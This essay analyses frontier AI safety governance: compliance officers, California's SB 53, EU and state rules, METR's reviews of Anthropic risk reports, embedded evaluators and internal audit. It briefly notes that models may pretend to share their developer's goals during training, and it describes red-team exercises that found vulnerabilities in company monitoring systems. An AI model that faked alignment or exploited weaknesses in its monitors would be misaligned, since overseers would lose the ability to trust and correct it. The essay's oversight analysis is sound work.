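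A company with a weak framework can still break the law. A framework that left out internal use altogether would not comply. A company that promises to release models only with adequate safeguards might also break that promise by releasing one with plainly inadequate safeguards. But the attorney general would then have to prove in court that the safeguards were inadequate, which would be much harder than proving that a test never took place, because experts disagree on questions of adequacy.

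The rule on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's mistaken description of its classifiers in February might qualify for this exemption, depending on what the company knew and how carefully it had checked. An officer who verifies such claims before publication therefore protects the company as well as the public.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more. Companies may worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

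SB 53 helps an officer who thinks the safeguards are too weak mainly by protecting whistleblowers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the officer and the officer's staff. The company can't punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe these pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the company broke a rule. However, the law doesn't protect an officer who refuses to approve a release but doesn't report a danger.

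### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their main safety framework. Anthropic says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the most important measures against catastrophic risk rather than cover every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas SB 53 gives the term a specific threshold.

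Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident that killed 100 people could therefore count under the law but fall well short of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe harm.

OpenAI's two frameworks also cover different subjects. Its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, includes harmful manipulation, which is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories. A separate document is useful because combining both sets of definitions could make the text harder to follow.

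Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei has a point that a company would make fewer promises in a voluntary policy if every one could lead to a lawsuit. But a company with two documents can put its most demanding promises in the one that the attorney general is less likely to enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, and a company could do so without committing to any particular step. Breaking a stricter rule in the voluntary policy might then have no legal consequence, unless the company had also misled people about it.

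The officer's remit also becomes less clear. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't put Anthropic's officer in charge of the compliance framework. If the legal department handles that framework, the officer and the lawyers could each assume that the other had checked a safeguard. The simplest solution would be to list every commitment in both documents and make one person responsible for each.

### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

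The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring both kinds of check. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

The code also divides responsibility for risk into four parts:

- oversight, for instance by a committee of the board
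- ownership, by the executives whose work creates the risk
- support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer
- assurance to the board that the company's way of managing risk is adequate, for instance by internal audit.

A company can use this arrangement to be presumed compliant with the rule on responsibilities only if the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for core business such as research or product development. A chief science officer or chief architect would therefore be a poor fit. Anthropic could give the European role to someone else and keep a founder as its Responsible Scaling Officer, but that would raise the question of why the same separation isn't useful for its own policy.

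New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, like California's SB 53. The legislature originally passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made adequacy a legal test. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to SB 53.

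Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could discover missing tests that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. But auditors who only compared the company's conduct with its framework would still pass the company that promised ten attacks on its filter and made ten. They would have to assess the filter itself to review an officer's judgement that it was good enough.

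President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Its subjects include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. An external auditor and a board committee could give an officer valuable support, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

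### Anthropic's two outside reviews

Anthropic separates checking procedure from judging adequacy more explicitly than the laws do, by promising a different outside review for each. In the procedural compliance review, a third party checks whether the company kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In an external review, experts assess the reasoning and conclusions of a Risk Report.

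| | Procedural compliance review | External review |
|---|---|---|
| **When it must happen** | About once a year | When a Risk Report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it |
| **Who chooses the reviewer** | Anthropic | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval |
| **Rules on conflicts of interest** | None stated | No financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff |
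| **What the reviewer sees** | Not stated | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions |
| **Publication** | Not required | Required for the mandatory review; the Trust can request a public or private one |

A procedural reviewer could fail Anthropic for a late Risk Report but not for a weak test. Even in this limited role, the lack of a stated rule on conflicts of interest is a weakness, because compliance can depend on how a rule is read, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. A reviewer who hopes for another contract might accept the company's reading too easily. The reviewer also examines only the "main" procedural commitments, and Anthropic doesn't list which ones those are.

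The rules for external review are much more demanding. The conflict-of-interest rules apply to the reviewers and to everyone above them in their organisation. That organisation's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous behaviour can mislead, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's goals during training. They comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its analysis is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions are justified.

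The Trust gained its power to request reviews and approve reviewers in April 2026. This power matters because the automatic trigger for a review depends partly on the people under review. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find that a report has significant redactions, so the officer can't block that finding alone. But only Anthropic can decide that a model is past the research threshold and therefore highly capable. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought in November that the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold had already been crossed. Her opinion would not have triggered a review, but a request from the Trust would have.

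External review also comes late. Reviewers can receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. Reviewers then have 30 days, so they could finish as late as 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic wants external reviews to be completed before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later. Under the current schedule, a reviewer is more likely to influence the next decision than the one under review.

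### What METR found

METR has done most of these reviews so far. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, also published a pilot review of an earlier report.

METR's harshest criticism concerned the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

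Much of the problem came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, its questions weren't detailed enough and their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

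A procedural reviewer could have found the missing answer by comparing the responses with the published total. The other flaws took more expertise to recognise and probably mattered more. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could automate their work, and all 15 say no. The 95% upper bound on the share of researchers who would say yes is about 18%, because at that rate all 15 would say no only 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). If only 14 had answered, all saying no, the bound would rise only to about 19%. Nor can any count establish whether the researchers are good judges of the model.

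METR also thought Anthropic's argument was incomplete because it covered what would happen if a model fully automated research but left out the danger of a large acceleration before that point. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have fixed this omission.

With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. But by May it had other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. So METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but maintained that the report hadn't established it.

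Separate verdicts on a report's argument and its conclusion are useful to anyone overseeing an officer. The officer and the chief executive had approved a report whose conclusion appears to have been right but whose argument was too weak. If METR had published only its view of the risk, Anthropic would have looked careful. METR's criticism gave the company improvements to make, such as using a larger sample and looking for evidence that would reveal faster progress earlier.

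METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published a second review covering the planned changes. It advised readers to use the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. Similarly, in March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping both reviews public is sensible, because the first is better evidence of what the company's own process had approved.

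How much reviewers can find depends heavily on their access. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could test the reasoning but had little chance of discovering whether a described safeguard was switched off. Anthropic also had a much broader right to veto that review than its policy allows for a full external review, where it can restrict only confidential information.

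METR had access to far more information for its November review of the section on automated research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In thezvi's account, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so even with this much access, METR's range was consistent with the threshold being met or not met.

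Readers could not check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

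That is a plausible reason to withhold the details. But if McCandlish is the current Responsible Scaling Officer, as NDTV reports, he was defending limits on what the public could learn from a review of decisions that were partly his. Asking the Trust to approve important redactions would separate the job of making those decisions from the job of limiting what the public learns about them.

### Evaluators inside the company

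On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are embedded evaluators, meaning they work inside a developer but are not its employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

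The METR group can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share some details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the group separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted material. This is an improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

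Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing a critical review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

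Embedded evaluators can do both of the officer's tasks. They can use their access to internal systems to check whether a test took place, and their expertise to judge whether it was any good. METR had already shown the value of this on a smaller scale. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research employees found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system after a similar three-week exercise. A compliance check might never reveal such vulnerabilities, because a company can have them without breaking any rule.

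None of the reported terms lets METR stop a release. An evaluator who found a serious flaw the day before a launch could try to persuade the officer and could later publish the objection. The prospect of publication gives executives a strong reason to listen, but the objection may be published only after the model has caused harm.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Most importantly, bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

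METR's independence is stronger in its funding than in its access to models. It relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it. But it would struggle to do this work without the access and free use of models that AI companies provide. An evaluator could hesitate to publish a harsh review if the company might then refuse further reviews.

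Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes laws that would require frontier developers to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The laws would also let the government block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer couldn't pick the most lenient one.

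An officer who judged a model unsafe would then have a regulator to appeal to. How much that helped would depend on how easily the regulator could act. Calvin thought a draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model and would override significant parts of state law. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

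### Internal audit

A company can also set up its own check that doesn't depend on the officer. Schuett argues for this in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model, usually report to the board through its audit committee. They assess whether the company's risk management practices are adequate and effective.

Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. The more accurate picture would be especially useful at companies where directors learn about safety mainly from the executives who approve releases. An auditor could sample approved releases, collect the objections staff had raised, and compare them with what the board was told. That would show whether criticism reached the directors,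 without the auditor having to decide who was right.

One objection is that most auditors don't know enough about AI to judge whether safeguards are adequate. An auditor can learn that a company tests its filters every month, but may not notice that all the tests use the same kind of attack. Schuett acknowledges that the benefits of an audit team depend on whether its members can spot bad practice. He also warns that audits create friction and that senior management can gain influence over the auditors. A clean report from a team that doesn't understand the tests could leave the board worse informed, because directors might stop asking questions.

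The objection is weaker for some of the failures that have happened. An auditor would have needed hardly any knowledge of biology to discover that Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors, because auditors are used to checking whether a control covers everything it should. They would need specialists to judge, for example, whether 85% is the right mark on CoBench.

An audit team could hire those specialists or borrow them from an outside evaluator. Borrowing specialists from the safety team would be cheaper, but those specialists might audit their own tests. Few people can judge these tests well, so every specialist an audit team hires may leave one fewer for the officer.

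## Whether one officer should do both tasks

Because so few people can judge these tests, a company has to choose their roles carefully. One officer could both check procedure and judge the safeguards, or the company could divide the work in one of two ways.

| Design | Who checks procedure? | Who judges the safeguards? | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single officer** | The officer | The same officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the judgement with the chief executive |
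| **Two posts** | A verification officer who reports to the board | A safety officer who approves releases | Meta, where a launch review and a governance function check procedure and two officers judge |
| **Outside judge** | An officer inside the company | An outside body that can refuse a release | None in frontier AI; medicines in the European Union |

In the two-post design, neither officer manages the other. A verification officer who worked for the safety officer would have to report their own boss's mistakes, which most people are reluctant to do.

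### The argument for separation

The usual argument for a separate verifier goes like this:

1. People are poor checkers of their own decisions.
2. An officer who approves a release and then oversees compliance is checking their own decision.
3. So another person should do the checking.

Anthropic's record partly supports the first premise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the February Risk Report, and METR then found that one section didn't adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic has also found many of its own mistakes, including the four shortfalls of 2024 and the gap in its classifiers. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. People find some of their own mistakes but struggle with those that come from a belief they still hold. An officer who thinks one attempt per question is enough could spot a missed deadline as easily as anyone,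 but will see nothing wrong with test settings that allow only one attempt.

This is a problem for the argument, because it suggests that a second person is most useful for reviewing judgements, but the conclusion is that this person should do the procedural checks. Defenders of separation can reply that the officer may also have a motive to overlook a plain breach. If the officer discovers after a launch that a required test never took place, reporting it means admitting that they approved the release without noticing.

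The weakness of the second premise is that this motive depends on when the check happens. The premise is mostly false before a release, when the officer is mostly checking the work of testers and engineers and has no approval to defend. It holds after the release, because a complaint about a missing test is then also a complaint about the officer who approved the release.

So the argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that someone other than the officer should investigate complaints about releases the officer approved, review the officer's interpretations of unclear rules, and re-examine a sample of past approvals. The officer could still do the checks before a launch. Appointing a separate verification officer would be a simple way to arrange this, but an internal audit team could also do the work.

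### The argument for one post

Defenders of a single post argue that nobody can judge a test without knowing how it was run. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 200 attempts at a dangerous task, a rate of 5%. Someone who reads the logs would find that a software tool the model needed had crashed in 100 of those attempts, so its success rate was 10% when the tool worked. A verification officer could correctly report that all 200 attempts took place, and a safety officer who saw only that report would underestimate the model's success rate by half.

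This shows that the safety officer needs the logs, but someone else could check them too. Having two people read the same records would take extra time, but a company could reserve its scarce biologists for judging adequacy and hire people with more common skills for most of the procedural checks.

Divided responsibility is a more serious problem, because each officer may be less careful when the other is there. Suppose a single officer working carefully has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. Two equally careful officers working independently would find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). But if each relied on the other and their individual chances fell to 35%, they would find it only about 58% of the time (1 − 0.65²), slightly less often than the single officer.

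Two officers could also leave a gap between their jobs. The safety officer might assume that the verification officer had confirmed that a filter covered every user, when the verification officer had confirmed only that it passed its tests. But a single officer can miss things too. Anthropic has one officer for both tasks, yet its classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months.

The rules for making medicines offer a partial remedy. The official who certifies a batch can delegate many tasks and rely on other people's quality systems, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", in the words of a draft quoted in *EU-GMP*. A safety officer could get similar assurance by personally rechecking a few of the facts that the case for release depends on most.

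### The Qualified Person for medicines

That official is called a Qualified Person. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires medicine manufacturers to have at least one permanently available. A Qualified Person must certify each batch before the company can sell it. *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), a post by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, says the certificate means that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law, good manufacturing practice and the marketing authorisation.

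A regulator judges the medicine itself before granting the marketing authorisation, which is the permission to sell it. The Qualified Person therefore doesn't have to decide whether the medicine is safe or effective enough. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the company that holds the authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety and effectiveness, while the Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that each batch matches what the regulator approved.

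Suppose the approved specification calls for 95 to 105 milligrams of the active ingredient in each tablet, and the tablets in one batch contain 93. The Qualified Person must not release the batch, even if a doctor thinks 93 would work just as well.

The job still includes some judgement. For example, the Qualified Person could certify a batch that was mixed for ten minutes too long if it met every specification and an assessment found a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. *Unexpected Deviations and the Role of the QP* explains that the specifications include tests during production as well as on the finished medicine. An industry guide, also titled *Annex 16*, adds that the exception covers only unexpected deviations, so a company can't use it for planned ones.

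EU law also makes an exception to separation by letting the holder of a manufacturing authorisation serve as the Qualified Person if they have the right qualifications. The EU allows this self-review partly because the standard is exact and someone else approved it. A regulator could test the tablets and prove the certificate wrong, and manufacturers must let EU inspectors in at any time.

An officer who only verifies is enough when someone competent has already judged the standard and the product can be compared with it. Without that earlier judgement, the officer could certify batches of a harmful medicine because they match the standard.

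### Does frontier AI meet that condition?

A new AI model is more like a new medicine than a new batch of an approved one. Its developer may have changed the training, abilities and safeguards all at once, so approval of an earlier model doesn't show that the new one is safe.

No outside authority has approved the standard either. Developers write their own frameworks, and the White House accord of September 2026 leaves that largely unchanged. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator both check whether a company's controls work as intended. The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though the companies will meet to develop standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a filter works as its designers intended even if no one outside the company has judged the intended level of protection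 adequate.

Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that a different arrangement would probably be best, in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. In June 2026, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. His November essay was still only an early outline of possible legislation.

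A law would also need competent people to apply it. Anthropic concedes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports, and calls its own attempt an experiment. According to Clubic, it asks that its embedded evaluators have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. A body that replaced the officer's judgement would also need the power to refuse a release.

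An outside judge would also depend on the company for evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, it had its own earlier estimates of how well Claude models handled long software tasks, but much of the other evidence, including test results and information about safeguards, came from Anthropic. An outside judge therefore needs a good verifier inside the company, because mistakes in the records could lead to a wrong verdict.

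A rough outside standard is arguably better than waiting, since medicines regulators didn't begin with perfect standards either. This seems most promising for better-understood dangers. An outside body could probably set a useful minimum for filters against known biological weapons sooner than for safeguards against models that hide their goals.

The comparison with batches also works better after a release. Once someone has judged a model and its safeguards, the company may offer the same package through its website and cloud providers, and to contractors. An officer can check each route against the approved description, much as a Qualified Person checks a batch. But at release, somebody inside the company still has to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

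### A warning the night before launch

Suppose a company has completed every step in its framework and will launch a model on Tuesday morning. On Monday evening, a university laboratory emails to warn that models of this kind become much better at planning how to produce a toxin when users connect them to a chemistry program released the week before. The company has not tested its model with that program.

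A single officer could postpone the launch within an hour, because they know what the tests covered and have the authority to refuse. The officer should record when the emailed warning arrived, why it justified a delay and what new result would allow the launch. But an officer who approved the model on Friday may be too ready to believe that the warning changes nothing. If the launch goes ahead, the file will still look complete, and nobody else has a duty to ask about the warning.

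If two officers split the tasks, the verification officer's certificate remains correct, so the safety officer has to act on the warning. The safety officer records the new decision, and the verification officer records whether anyone answered the warning. This arrangement fails if the warning reaches only the verification officer, who assumes that the safety officer has seen it. The company could prevent that by sending urgent warnings to both officers and making the safety officer responsible for replying.

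A judge outside the company may not answer before morning. The inside officer has no authority to decide how dangerous the chemistry program is, and would have to certify the completed file unless the rules allowed a temporary hold. If they did, the officer would record the hold and send the email to the judge. However, a large company might receive dozens of warnings a week, most of them mistaken, and someone inside would have to make a safety judgement about which were serious enough to stop a launch.

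### A missed test and good evidence

Now suppose that the framework requires a trial in which 40 beginners attempt laboratory work with the model's help. A flood closes the laboratory and the trial never happens. Other evidence is reassuring. The model is a smaller version of one that showed little risk in the same trial. It does worse than the larger model on every other biology test, and outside experts who spent two weeks with it found it less useful.

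A single officer could reasonably approve the model. The record should contain two findings, that the company missed a required test and that the remaining evidence was strong enough anyway. The danger is that the officer will instead write that the company met the purpose of the test and mark it as a pass. After several such decisions, a reader of the file couldn't tell which tests the company had run.

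Two officers would handle this case better than one. The verification officer reports the missing trial to the board whatever the safety officer thinks of the model, and the safety officer explains separately why the release can go ahead. But the company has to decide whether a missed test blocks a release. If it does, a harmless model might wait months for the laboratory to reopen. If it doesn't, exceptions could become routine, so the board should see how many the safety officer grants each year.

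An outside judge could borrow the rules for medicines. If the judge had classed the trial as essential, the inside officer would record the omission, refuse to certify the model and ask the judge to accept other evidence. If the judge had classed the trial as one of several acceptable methods, the officer could record why missing it made a negligible difference and certify the model. The flood would count as unexpected, but a manager's decision to save money would not. This design fails if nobody classified the requirements in advance, or if the judge answers so slowly that a safe model is delayed needlessly.

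### When the chief executive disagrees

In the last case, the company has completed every required test, but testers got past the misuse filter in 3 of 200 attempts. The framework doesn't set a limit on how often this can happen. The officer judging the safeguards wants another month to fix the filter, while the chief executive thinks monitoring will catch anyone who gets through.

A single officer can refuse to sign off on a model, and the board should then receive the officer's reasons and the chief executive's reply before the launch so that it can settle the dispute. If the chief executive can replace the officer instead, the company loses the person who both judges adequacy and checks procedure. The replacement could approve the model and also decide whether the approval followed the rules.

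If two officers split the tasks, the safety officer refuses to approve the launch and records why. The verification officer can't settle whether the filter is good enough, but can tell the board if the chief executive launches the model without the required approval. But if the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety officer, the launch would follow the procedure and the verification officer would have no breach to report. A duty to report every rejected objection to the board, even when there is no breach, would close this gap.

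An outside body with legal power to refuse the release would be the strongest of the three here, because the chief executive could not dismiss or overrule it. It would publish its reasons where it safely could, and the inside officer would check that the company obeyed. But the body would first have to learn about the three successful attacks, and an inside officer whose only job was to confirm that the 200 attempts took place might not mention them.

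METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). A tester could then describe the attacks without a manager listening. Experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. If that continued under this design, a chief executive who lost the argument over one model could look for a more lenient evaluator for the next.
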